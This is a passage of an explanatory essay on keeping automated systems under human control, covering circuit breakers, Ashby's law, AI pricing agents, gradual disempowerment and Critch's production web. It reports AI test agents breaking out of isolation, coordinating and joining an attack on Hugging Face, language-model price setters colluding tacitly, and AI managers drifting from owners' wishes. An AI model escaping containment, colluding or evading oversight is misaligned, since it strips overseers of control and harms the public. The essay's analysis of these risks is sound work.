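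### Circuit breakers since 2010

The American stock market already had circuit breakers, rules that halt all trading after a large fall, but prices did not fall far enough on 6 May to trigger them. Regulators later tightened the thresholds. A fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 now halts trading for 15 minutes, unless it is nearly closing time, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. On 9 March 2020, as the pandemic spread, a 7% fall halted trading less than five minutes after the market opened, according to *Wall Street circuit breakers* (Morris, 2020).

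A separate rule for individual shares bars trades in most large companies at more than 5% above or below the average price of the previous five minutes. If that average is $25, the limits are $23.75 and $26.25. If the lowest asking price falls to $23.75, trading in the share stops for five minutes unless traders accept or withdraw the orders at that price within 15 seconds. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 97,195 times that a share reached a limit that year and 10,763 pauses, so trading continued without a pause in almost nine cases out of ten. The counts don't show how many pauses prevented a crash, since some of those shares would have recovered anyway.

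American exchanges plan to start trading through most of the night in December 2026. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets wider price limits for those hours, usually 20%, without automatic pauses. An exchange can still halt trading in a share if the limits are preventing traders from finding a sensible price.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

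The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby had explained in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) why an alert supervisor could not have done the work of these limits. Imagine a controller who faces *D* possible disturbances and has *R* possible responses. Assume that, under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Each response can then bring at most one disturbance to the outcome the controller wants, so *R* responses can deal with at most *R* disturbances. The number of different outcomes therefore can't be lower than

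*D*/*R*.

If a controller has three responses and faces nine disturbances, at least three outcomes remain possible. It needs nine responses to guarantee a single outcome. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety.

Speed matters because it limits how many responses a person can make. If a price can go up or down every second, it can follow 2¹⁵, or 32,768, different paths over fifteen seconds. A supervisor who needs five seconds to choose between two actions can make three choices in that time, giving 2³, or 8, possible sequences. That leaves at least 4,096 possible outcomes. A second supervisor who chooses independently lowers that minimum only to 512. A program that chooses every second could respond to every price move, but real trading programs act far more often than once a second.

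A limit set in advance avoids the problem because people do the thinking beforehand and a program applies the result in milliseconds. Ashby's assumption also doesn't hold for a halt, which gives every path the same outcome (nobody trades), so the exchange doesn't need a separate response to each one. But a halt stops useful trades along with harmful ones, and people must still decide what to do when it ends, though by then they have had time to think.

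Setting limits in advance isn't enough if they apply to the wrong thing. The firms whose programs stopped on 6 May had also set limits beforehand, but each firm's limit removed a possible buyer while the sellers carried on. The exchange's pause stopped both sides at once.

### Programs that learned to keep prices high

A pricing program can harm customers for months without any sudden movement that would trigger a circuit breaker. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and three colleagues showed how this could happen by simulating a market in which two firms each let a program set prices repeatedly. Demand for each firm's product depended on both prices, and each unit cost 1 to make. With 100 potential customers in each round, the profits are as follows.

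| | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| **Both charge the competitive price, 1.47** | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| **Both charge what a monopolist would, 1.92** | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| **First firm cuts to 1.66, second stays at 1.92** | 41.2 | 20.0 |

A firm that undercuts the high price gains 7.5 in that round. If its rival then charges the competitive price in every later round, the firm's best response is to match it, and it earns 11.4 less in each of those rounds. As with the two insurers, this threat is enough to keep a patient firm from undercutting.

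The programs had to discover this by trial and error, using a method called Q-learning. Each program kept a table of estimates of how much profit would eventually follow from each price in each situation. In the main version it could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the last round's pair, so there were 225 situations and 3,375 estimates. It usually chose the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tried one at random. After each round it corrected the estimate for the price it had just used:

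new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit now + *δ* × best estimate for the next situation),

where *α* sets how fast the program learns and *δ* how much it values later profits.

Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they could communicate only through prices. Yet their profits ended up 70 to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. At 85%, each firm would earn about 32 per round. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price once, the other cut its price too, and both returned to the high price over several rounds. This suggests the programs had learned something like a punishment, rather than simply failing to find lower prices. But the learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds, and few firms could afford so many mistakes in a real market.

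Stephanie Assad and three colleagues looked for the same effect at German petrol stations, where pricing software had become widely available by 2017. They didn't know which stations used it, so they identified likely users by looking for stations that suddenly began to change prices more often and respond to rivals faster. In the 2020 version of their study, where only two stations competed, profit margins didn't change if one adopted the software but rose by about 28% if both did. Stations with no competitor nearby gained nothing, which counts against the idea that the software was just better at judging demand. Margins began to rise about a year after both stations had adopted, which is consistent with the programs needing time to learn, although the researchers couldn't examine the programs themselves.

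### Language models as price setters

Language models don't need the long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had separate copies of GPT-4 set prices for the two firms in Calvano's market. In every round, each copy received its costs, up to 100 rounds of past prices, its own results and notes it had written to itself. They told each copy to maximise long-run profit, but told it nothing about cooperating or about who was setting the other firm's price.

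Prices ended up above the competitive level well before the end of each 300-round run. Small differences in the wording of the instructions affected how far above. One set also told the program not to do anything to undermine profitability, while another included a reminder that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. Prices were considerably higher under the first set, and total profits came close to a monopolist's, although a regulator who read those instructions would find nothing to object to.

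Fish and colleagues also tested whether the programs' written reasoning affected what they charged. When the researchers reset a run to an earlier round and replaced a program's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the program charged substantially more. But only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the notes mentioned price wars, so avoiding them can only partly explain the high prices. The researchers obtained similar results in a later check with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models chose how much of several goods to produce and divided the markets between them.

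People can behave this way too. Fish and colleagues cite a study of human managers by Han, Huffman and Liu, in which those with higher cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while the others were keener to undercut competitors. Two capable managers might therefore have reached the same prices as the machines. But now any corner shop and its nearby competitor can each rent a capable AI price setter.

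### Price-fixing without an agreement

Under American law, price-fixing generally requires an agreement between firms, and there is none when two programs separately learn to follow each other's prices. Recent changes mostly concern software or data that competitors share. In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that Las Vegas hotels hadn't broken the law merely by each licensing the same pricing software. In November 2025 RealPage, whose software recommends rents to competing landlords, agreed to a proposed settlement with the Justice Department that restricts its use of their private data. New York banned landlords from coordinating rents through such software the following month. A California law in force since January 2026 prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. Probably none of this would apply to two firms that each told their own language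 model to maximise profit.

Prosecutors have warned that they won't accept ignorance as an excuse. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." They also cite a 2026 study by Adams and colleagues, which found that markups grew faster at firms that had adopted AI pricing. This finding fits the experiments, but firms that buy such software may differ from the rest in other ways, and a markup can also rise because costs fall.

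The managers could easily intervene but have little reason to, since they see that profits are up and may not know why. Customers would gain from lower prices, but a motorist sees only two stations charging similar prices, much as they would under competition. Economists needed data on thousands of stations to notice the German pattern. Human review fails here more from lack of variety than from lack of speed, because a regulator can't tell from one price whether it is too high, and there are millions of prices to check.

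A rule set in advance could still help if it changed what the programs learn. Justin Johnson and colleagues showed in 2023 that an online marketplace can make Q-learning programs compete harder by giving more visibility to sellers that cut their prices. The marketplace's owner doesn't have to detect collusion to do this, but it does need a reason to want lower prices, and it may not always have one if it takes a percentage of every sale.

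### Programs that pay people

Umang Bhatt, who studies trustworthy AI at Cambridge, is more concerned with what machines ask people to do. His *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World* (2026) discusses AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. They can file an insurance claim but can't walk round the car to photograph the dent, so they ask a person to do it. Bhatt fears that people will end up "less in the loop and more on call". He writes that a doctor exercises authority when approving a treatment plan, but serves as a thermometer when a program asks only whether the patient has a fever.

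He points to RentAHuman, a website that the software engineers Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched in February 2026. People list what they will do, and AI agents can book them. The Debrief's *Are AI Agents Hiring Humans to Do ‘Meatspace’ Tasks* reported in the site's first month that it claimed over 500,000 offers from people. According to Semafor, the site later had more than 11,000 job advertisements, including one paying $30 an hour to count pigeons in Washington.

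Neither figure measures completed work, and nobody seems to have published a count of tasks that agents ordered and people were paid for. Semafor also reports the best example of a completed job, a small one in which an agent helping to run a convention noticed that the beer was running low and paid someone to bring more. A reporter looked for work on the site for two days and earned nothing, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). Critics told The Debrief that the site was more of a stunt than a real job market. Even if every advertisement was genuine, there were about 45 offers of labour for each one, so most of the people who signed up can't have found work there.

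In the cases described in any detail, people set the goals. The convention's organisers presumably wanted their guests to have enough to drink, and the agent only chose the means. Another user, Alex Finn, was astonished when his agent acquired a phone number overnight and rang him, but it rang to ask for its next assignment. The delivery company's dispatch program is a stronger example of a machine directing people, since it sends six hundred riders across a city every evening, but the company's managers set its goal too.

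Unpaid requests may become a bigger problem than paid ones. Bhatt mentions an agent that reportedly phoned more than 80 restaurants to ask about ingredients. If each call took two minutes, staff spent over two and a half hours answering one person's question. Like the tin smelter, which paid nothing for the river, the person who sent the agent paid nothing for the staff's time.

Bhatt suggests setting a limit in advance on how many questions an agent may put to people each hour. A limit on how many questions each person receives would protect people better. If forty hospital staff each have an agent limited to three questions an hour, the most helpful nurse on the ward could still get 120 an hour. Bhatt also wants agents to keep records of whom they ask and why, and wants developers to stay liable when an agent gets a person to click "approve", so that the person isn't blamed for a decision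 the agent had in effect already made.

A worker can refuse an errand but may not know what it is for. One person might agree to photograph the front of a house, and another to ask the neighbours when the owners will be away. Each errand seems harmless, and only someone who saw both would suspect a burglary. The company that runs the hiring site is more likely to see both than any of the workers are.

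### Agents that coordinated without being told to

According to METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing in the summer of 2026 found a way to communicate, although they were meant to be isolated from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 eventually took part in the July attack on Hugging Face (Shivam, 2026).

A group can therefore act together even if nobody outside it gives it a leader or a common plan. Some of the agents may have coordinated the rest, but no person had to appoint them. The 700 may still have been more like List's workers on strike than a single group agent.

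Removing one participant from such a group would probably achieve little, since about 500 of the agents never joined and the activity went ahead without them. Looking for a ringleader could also fail if another agent can take over the role. Reviewing everything the agents write, some 70,000 messages and files, would take one person 583 hours at half a minute each, or more than fourteen working weeks.

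The limits most likely to work apply to every agent at once, such as limits on which computers they can reach and whether they can exchange messages. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents isolated, so setting a limit beforehand is no use unless somebody also checks that it holds. If an alarm had stopped the test at the first message between two agents, people would have had one message to read.

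## Would people keep their influence if machines did most of the work?

People might lose influence even if no machine disobeys anybody. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test meant to contain them, everyone could agree afterwards that something had gone wrong. There is no such failure when a company replaces its accountants with software, or a ministry lets a program draft its regulations, and the software works as intended. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that enough changes of this kind could leave people unable to direct their economies, cultures and governments, perhaps permanently.

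### Implicit alignment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present, but that nothing guarantees they will continue to. They use "alignment", a term AI researchers usually apply to single AI systems, for the degree to which a system gives people what they want. People keep society aligned partly by explicit means such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Society also needs people's work and cooperation, which gives those in power a reason to treat people better than they otherwise would, even if they don't care about them. Kulveit and colleagues call this effect implicit alignment. For example, a government that wants tax revenue needs citizens who are healthy and educated enough to earn an income, and a dictator needs soldiers who will obey.

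If AI did most of the work, the need for people would shrink. Explicit means of control would weaken too, because a strike achieves nothing if the employer can manage without the strikers. AI systems might also be better than people at pursuing the harmful rewards that society already offers, such as profits from addictive products. Kulveit and colleagues think that losses of influence in one part of society would then spread to the others, until people could no longer command resources or affect what happens. At the extreme, people might be unable to feed themselves. The researchers count this as an existential catastrophe, one that permanently destroys humanity's prospects, even if no machine attacked anyone.

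The paper points out that implicit alignment is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. For the same reason, nobody can measure how much of people's present influence depends on it.

### Workers who are also customers

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of GDP, the part paid to people for their work, at about 60%. They say this share has been remarkably stable for over a century, but the data set they cite, the Penn World Table, begins in 1950.

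The two figures are linked, since most people can spend only because they work. A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want wages, and she can pay for it because another employer wanted her work. A business that cares only about money therefore has to find out what people like. If the money stopped going to workers, businesses would have less reason to find out what they like.

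Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does sums, but a person has to decide which ones to do. AI may eventually do both. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms to replace workers with AI, as it pushed the two insurers to drop their reviews. A firm can copy a trained program in minutes, while a new lawyer takes years to train. Employers also pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human staff but not for software. Students may stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which would leave employers short of skilled people and give them another reason to automate.

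While this happens, wages could rise at first and then collapse before machines have taken over every task, as they do in a simplified model in the paper. Rising wages would therefore be weak evidence that workers were safe.

### From 60% of output to 10%

Suppose a country produces 100 units of output a year and workers receive 60% of it. AI then triples output to 300, while the workers' share falls to 10%. Total wages fall from 60 to 30, and the other 270 goes to the owners of companies, land and machines. A tax of about 11% on that 270 would raise 30, enough to bring workers' income back to 60.

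| | Before | After, without the tax | After, with the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Output** | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| **Wages** | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| **Payments from the tax** | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| **Workers' total income** | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| **Workers' share of output** | 60% | 10% | 20% |

With the tax, workers can buy as much as before, but their share of output is a third of what it was. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It matters whenever people have to outbid one another, such as for land or election advertising. Workers used to have 60 to spend and owners had 40. Workers still have 60, but owners now have 240 after tax. To give workers 60% of output again, the government would have to tax the owners at about 56%.

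Absolute disempowerment means that people struggle to meet even their basic needs in an economy that looks rich. Suppose that workers spend half of their income of 60 on food, housing and energy, and that AI companies bid up the price of land and electricity until these necessities cost three times as much. They would then cost 90, more than the workers' whole income, even with the tax. Workers could not afford their basic needs even if films and software were almost free.

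The source of the workers' income has also changed, and half of it now depends on a political decision. A parliament could abolish the tax without losing anything it needed to keep the economy running, whereas an employer who stopped paying wages used to lose the workers.

### Ideas that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a population of beliefs, habits and stories that compete to spread. Some spread because they help the people who adopt them, as recipes do, and others because they exploit people's weaknesses. But all of them have needed people to carry them, which has limited the harm they could do. A belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. An ideology that AI systems could write, spread and act on wouldn't face the same limit.

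The paper's early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted its outbursts and newspapers reported them, so the outbursts entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies would then adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and people did much of the copying because it fascinated them. The case shows that a pattern of behaviour can pass from one AI system to another through human culture, but not that it can spread without people.

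People could lose influence over culture even while their own art flourished. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America. Many Indigenous artists now have better tools and larger audiences than their ancestors did, but they live in states that other cultures dominate.

### Governments that no longer need taxpayers or soldiers

Rulers have needed ordinary people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Following the American sociologist Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need helped bring about public schooling and wider political rights. Even the autocratic governments of South Korea and Taiwan had to educate their workers, and the researchers consider this education a substantial cause of the later move to democracy in both places.

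AI could reduce all of these needs. A government could collect most of its revenue from a few AI companies. An automated force might have no one who could refuse to fire on a crowd, as soldiers and police officers sometimes do. If programs drafted and applied the laws, citizens might need another program to explain what the laws required of them. Elections could continue, but the winners would rely on AI for advice about what to do and would struggle to check whether officials had done it.

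The nearest existing cases are rentier states, which live largely on oil or similar income. Many of them tax their citizens lightly and give them little say in government. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared countries' histories over many decades and found no general tendency for oil to make governments more autocratic, but Michael Ross and others think that it has done so since the 1970s. Norway was a democracy long before it found large oil reserves in 1969 and has remained one, which suggests that established institutions can survive when a state depends less on taxpayers. But Norway still needed people as soldiers, teachers and oil workers, so its experience doesn't show what would happen if a state hardly needed them at all.

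### How one loss leads to others

Governments regulate markets, and public opinion restrains governments. These connections may help each part of society correct the others, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that they can also do damage. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence both legislators and the public's view of smoking. In the invented country, the owners would gain 30 a year by getting rid of the tax, as much as the workers earn in wages, so it would be worth spending almost that much on a campaign against it.

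Trying to fix one part of society can also make people rely more on another. The tax protects workers from the market by making them depend on the government, which gains economic leverage over them just as it needs them less. A government that protected people from manipulative AI content would have to decide what they were allowed to hear. If voters made more decisions directly to keep the government in check, manipulative content would do more damage.

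The history of tobacco also supports the opposite view. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965 and fewer than 12% did in 2022, after doctors, campaigners, courts and legislators had worked against an industry with far more money. So a correction can spread between markets, governments and culture, just as a loss of human influence can. But this correction took more than half a century, and with AI the doctors and legislators might rely on the industry's own products for advice.

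### Andrew Critch's production web

Companies want fewer rules and states fear falling behind other states. Both would feel the same pressures if different people ran them, so none of this requires a conspiracy. Andrew Critch described processes of this kind in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If somebody stops to look at something, the rest keep walking and the straggler hurries to catch up. Critch calls the process robust because it survives such interruptions, and agent-agnostic because different people lead at different times without changing where the group ends up. He says it can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to keep one member away.

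He applied this to AI in a story about what he calls the production web. Software companies sell a program that helps managers make more profitable decisions. It works so well that it replaces many managers, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Highly automated companies in mining, construction and energy begin to trade mostly with each other, because they can agree on deals faster than companies run by people. They retire their human staff on generous terms and sell people excellent goods at very low prices. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing. Courts can't find any harm, because under competition law they mainly consider whether customers are getting a good deal. By the time people realise that the companies are using up farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen, the companies' facilities are too well defended, and too necessary to everyday life, for anyone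 to shut them down.

Critch then changed the details. In a second version, programs replace engineers before managers. In a third, banks automate themselves instead of losing their business to digital currencies. Governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies, and the strict countries relent. Each version ends the same way because the pressure to produce faster is the same. Critch doesn't think it helps to call this pressure an agent. He thinks people should both make individual AI systems care about human survival and reduce competition between companies, because either alone might not be enough.

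A reader of the post objected that the companies in its story always adopt the most efficient method available. Real companies, especially large ones, can stay inefficient for years, and customers sometimes punish a company for automating. This could slow the events in the story, but it would stop them only if inefficient companies could survive indefinitely.

### Where the resources would go

Paul Christiano, an American AI alignment researcher, raised a more basic problem in the discussion that followed. A company belongs to its shareholders. If its AI managers really serve them, the company can automate everything, trade as fast as its rivals and still hand over the proceeds when the shareholders ask. Christiano asked how the aim of benefiting shareholders could disappear if every machine involved had that aim, and where the resources went instead. If oxygen were running out, an AI manager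 that served its owners would try to secure some for them. He also asked why the manager wouldn't just tell the board what was happening.

Critch replied that the board would already have given up those meetings. At first the AI manager would check its plans with the directors regularly, but this would slow the company down, so they would tell it to act without asking. It might warn them that it would then follow their wishes less closely, and they would tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board would want the others to stop doing this, but none would stop alone. Critch also thought of alignment as a matter of degree. If each decision preserves 99.99% of what the owners wanted and the errors compound, almost nothing is left after a million decisions.

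Christiano answered that a manager that keeps its owners happy day to day while drifting away from what they want is a standard example of a misaligned AI. He thought Critch had described the ordinary technical problem of alignment, and that researchers should concentrate on solving it. Critch wanted more researchers to work on how companies and countries could reach agreements with each other.

They disagreed partly about a word, but also about how much a company gains by neglecting its owners' wishes. Suppose that regular checks by the board make a company grow 1% a year more slowly than a rival without them. The rival needs about 70 years to double its size relative to the careful company, which leaves plenty of time to negotiate. If the difference is 10% a year, the rival needs only about seven years. Christiano thought the cost of looking after human interests would be tiny. He imagined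 someone who saves 95% of their income while everyone else saves 99%, and estimated that their share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the saving rate, the share falls by only about 31%.

His arithmetic is persuasive about consumption, because people could live very well on a small part of an enormous income. It is less persuasive about whether people could supervise the machines, since a person trying to approve each trade in the crash of May 2010 would have fallen behind within seconds.

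Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, added that a few governments could force companies to slow down, and that honest AI advisers would warn those governments in time. Critch feared that the change would be too gradual to prompt government leaders to meet. He gave at least a 10% chance that such competition would end in human extinction this century, though nobody has a reliable way to check such estimates. By 2024, as Kulveit and colleagues report, he thought there was a 50% chance that, after AI reached human-level general ability, people would gradually give up control and die out as a result.

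### Owning the machines

People who own shares might not need wages or payments funded by taxes. If the workers in the invented country owned a ninth of its capital, they would receive 30 of the 270 as owners, the same amount the tax would have given them. But most people own little capital. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out that labour is naturally spread out because nobody can accumulate brains, whereas a few people can own most of the companies. If machines replaced labour completely, inequality would therefore rise unless governments prevented it.

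Beren Millidge, an AI researcher whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, doubts that even the owners of capital would stay in charge. English landowners had most of the country's capital and controlled its politics when the Industrial Revolution began, yet industrialists overtook them within one or two centuries. Much of the new wealth came from factories and railways, which landowners didn't understand as well as farming. Investors today can't buy a share of every new company before it grows, and managers know far more about their companies than shareholders do.

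Millidge adds that any loss of share compounds. If the original owners lose 1% of their share to newcomers in each round of growth, they have half of it left after 69 rounds. He thinks established owners in a real economic revolution probably keep less than half of the new value. If they kept exactly half in each round, they would have about 3% of the economy after five rounds. If the economy also tripled in each round, they would still be more than seven times as rich as when they started. Millidge accepts that people may live much better while they lose control, which is again relative disempowerment.

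The comparison with landowners is imperfect, however, because they lost their position to other people, who had the right to own property. AI systems currently have no such right, so when one owner's share shrinks, another person's share grows, directly or through a company. For humanity to lose its capital, governments would have to let AI systems hold assets, or fail to stop them. Owners could also keep their shares but be unable to tell what their companies were doing, like the boards in Critch's story. This danger seems more likely, because most shareholders already leave decisions to managers they can't closely supervise.

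### Votes and the welfare state

*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a form of corporation for AI agents, the "A-corp", and considers the objection that A-corps would accumulate wealth and disempower people. It replies that people would still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments could direct payments to those who had lost their jobs. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) offers a historical argument for similar confidence. The countries that industrialised first had liberal institutions, and their democracies went on to build the welfare state, whereas Marx had expected industrial capitalism to keep making workers' lives worse. Jobs such as coal mining also gave way to jobs such as ultrasound technician, which nobody in the nineteenth century could have foreseen.

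Workers won these reforms while employers needed their work and governments needed them as soldiers, so it is hard to tell from history whether votes alone would have been enough. Pensioners are some evidence that votes might be enough, since most of them no longer work, yet they receive a large share of public spending in many rich democracies. But younger workers have their own reasons to support pensions, since they expect to grow old and would otherwise have to support their parents.

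Alaska is a closer comparison with the invented country. The state has no income tax, has relied heavily on oil revenue, and since 1982 has paid every eligible resident a yearly dividend from a fund it built with oil money. In 2016, after the oil price fell, the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that the dividend depends on the legislature's yearly budget, like other spending. Alaskans could vote throughout, and they still receive a dividend, so their votes gave them some influence. But the state could keep running after it halved the dividend, whereas an employer who halved everyone's wages would have lost most of its staff.

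### Resistance along the way

The philosopher Jedlička argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that gradual scenarios such as Kulveit and colleagues' contain feedback that makes things worse but none that slows them down. In Jedlička's view, they treat people mostly as onlookers and leave out much of what people would do in response. English textile workers smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects resistance to grow, partly because many of the people now at risk are skilled professionals who may be good at organising.

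He also doubts that every country would follow the same path. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese government can control companies and public debate more tightly. People's expectations could also change events, because if enough people believe AI will take their jobs, they may vote or revolt before it does.

This is a fair criticism of the claim that disempowerment would happen smoothly, but a weaker reason to expect people to keep their influence. The machine-breakers lost, and Jedlička accepts that current protests are too small to stop AI from spreading. He imagines open conflict between people who depend on AI companies and people whom AI has harmed, which may not be reassuring either. Differences between countries help only if the more cautious ones can keep up, because otherwise they face the same choice Japan did in 1853.

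Resistance makes it harder to argue that the loss would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) holds that people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. By this standard, automating a country's tax office would not permanently disempower its people while the country still had people who could run the office and a government able to put them back in charge.

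### Labour's share in 2026

American workers' share of output fell from 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026 to 52.9% in the second, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics began the series in 1947, according to Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026). The average for the decade so far is about 55.6%, according to UA.News' *Labor's share of US output falls to record 52.8%* (2026), which relays a report by Fortune. The Bureau calculates the share differently from the Penn World Table, so these figures aren't directly comparable with Kulveit and colleagues' 60%.

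This is the direction the theory predicts, but labour's share had been falling for decades before companies had chatbots. Daily Sabah attributes the long decline to weaker unions and factory jobs moving abroad, and mentions AI only as a possible recent cause. The figures also change after publication. In May, Talking Points Memo's *U.S. Workers Are Getting Record-Low Compensation Based on Their Productivity* reported the first-quarter share as 54.1%. The next quarterly report revised it to 53.7%, a change half as large as the fall that followed. Weekly earnings after inflation hardly changed in the first half of 2026, even as workers' share shrank.

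Evidence about young workers links job losses more directly to AI. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University studied payroll records and reported in August 2025 that employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed. They compared workers within the same firms, so a firm's general troubles can't explain the difference. Higher interest rates may still have contributed, or technology companies may have cut back after hiring too many people during the pandemic.

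Surveys of firms' AI use are hard to interpret. In the middle of 2025, about one American firm in ten told the Census Bureau that it used AI to produce goods or services. Later that year the Bureau began to ask about AI in any part of the business, and the share rose to nearly one in five. The survey counts a firm that uses AI to tidy up its emails the same as one that lets AI choose its suppliers. Forecasts can't replace such data. UA.News reports that two Goldman Sachs analysts think AI could automate tasks that take up a quarter of working hours but displace only 6 or 7% of jobs, and that they expect new jobs to appear.

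All of these figures concern income and employment, and people can lose influence without losing either. The employees of a fully staffed company may do whatever its software recommends. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want statisticians to also measure, for example, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems and how much money those systems spend without supervision. They also suggest tracking how complicated laws have become, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand them.

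### Remedies

Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent gradual disempowerment. Governments could require people to make critical decisions, restrict what AI systems may own, and tax AI revenue to support human work. The researchers expect these measures to be mainly stopgaps. The more the measures reduce profits, the harder companies will try to get around them, and a country that adopts them alone may fall behind other countries. An international agreement would reduce this pressure, as the penalty did for the insurers.

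Other proposals would make people more effective instead of holding AI back. They include faster and more representative democratic procedures, better forecasts of what a policy will do, and a requirement that AI systems explain legal and scientific work in terms people can follow. Each person might also have an AI delegate that negotiated for them as fast as other machines. A delegate would help only if it were faithful to the person it represented, and making it faithful is Christiano's technical problem. Rich people could probably afford better delegates. The paper also calls for research into how a whole society of people and machines could stay aligned, because people could lose control of the result even if every AI system did its job correctly.

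If implicit alignment is as important as Kulveit and colleagues believe, workers have more bargaining power now than they will after machines can replace them. They would do better to demand lasting rights early, such as a share in the ownership of AI companies or a dividend that a government can't cut in an ordinary budget. Countries could also keep enough trained people in courts, hospitals and tax offices to take the work back if automation went badly, though this would look wasteful in most years.

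Even a guaranteed income would not protect people's freedom. In the talk *Law, Liberty and Leviathan*, the Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg raised the possibility that material welfare will no longer depend on individual autonomy. Hayek's case for markets rested on knowledge that only people on the spot have. If AI systems could gather that knowledge and use it better, an economy could be productive without leaving anyone free to choose. Stockholm University's *Law, Singletons, and Leviathan* describes a research project, with Sandberg as a manager, on whether societies should then discard liberty, dignity and equality before the law. It calls the conclusion that they should "seemingly unattractive".

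The conclusion follows only if economic output was the sole reason to value liberty. Otherwise, institutions have to protect autonomy as well as welfare, because a government could provide one without the other. The government of the invented country could pay workers the full 60 while forbidding them to change jobs, start a business or vote on the tax, and every number in the table would be the same. Protecting autonomy would sometimes mean accepting a worse result by the usual measures. For example, a patient might refuse the treatment a program recommends. A town might keep a planning committee of residents even if software could choose better sites for new houses, because residents who never make such decisions may forget how.

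## Who can stop or redirect the development of advanced AI?

Most remedies for gradual disempowerment depend on someone being able to slow or redirect AI development. Company boards, executives, staff, investors, chip suppliers and governments all have some power to do so, and most of them tried to use it between 2023 and 2026. Their success depended on their legal powers and on the losses that using those powers would have caused.

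### Tracking and tracing

Critics of autonomous weapons feared that nobody would answer for a wrongful killing. Starting from that concern, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set two conditions for people to control a machine that acts by itself. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The tracing condition requires its conduct to be traceable to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts responsibility for it.

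Tracking depends on how a system would behave if circumstances changed. Suppose a drone's only operator would want it to hold fire if a school bus drove up. The drone tracks that reason only if it would hold fire when the bus came and continue its attack otherwise. A drone with a jammed trigger doesn't track the reason, because it couldn't fire whether or not a bus came. Tracing fails if the operator wrongly believes that the drone can recognise a bus.

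*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) uses Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's distinction between a person's proximal reasons, which are narrow and close in time, such as an intention to brake now, and more distant ones, such as wanting safe roads. A machine can track the first kind perfectly but not the second. The food-delivery company's dispatch program responds at once when the managers change its target, but it doesn't respond to their wish that nobody should get hurt.

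The two conditions are harder to apply to AI development than to a drone because, as *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) points out, they suit systems with sharp boundaries. Several companies racing each other have no common chain of design, so each company could meet both conditions while the industry as a whole met neither. The conditions also don't account for what an executive would lose by stopping. An executive may understand a dangerous training run and accept responsibility for it, but let it continue because stopping would let a rival take the market. The run is then traceable to the executive, but it doesn't track the executive's reasons for stopping it.

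### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 the board of a nonprofit controlled OpenAI. The directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission of benefiting humanity, not to investors, and they could dismiss the chief executive without anyone else's approval. On Friday 17 November four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

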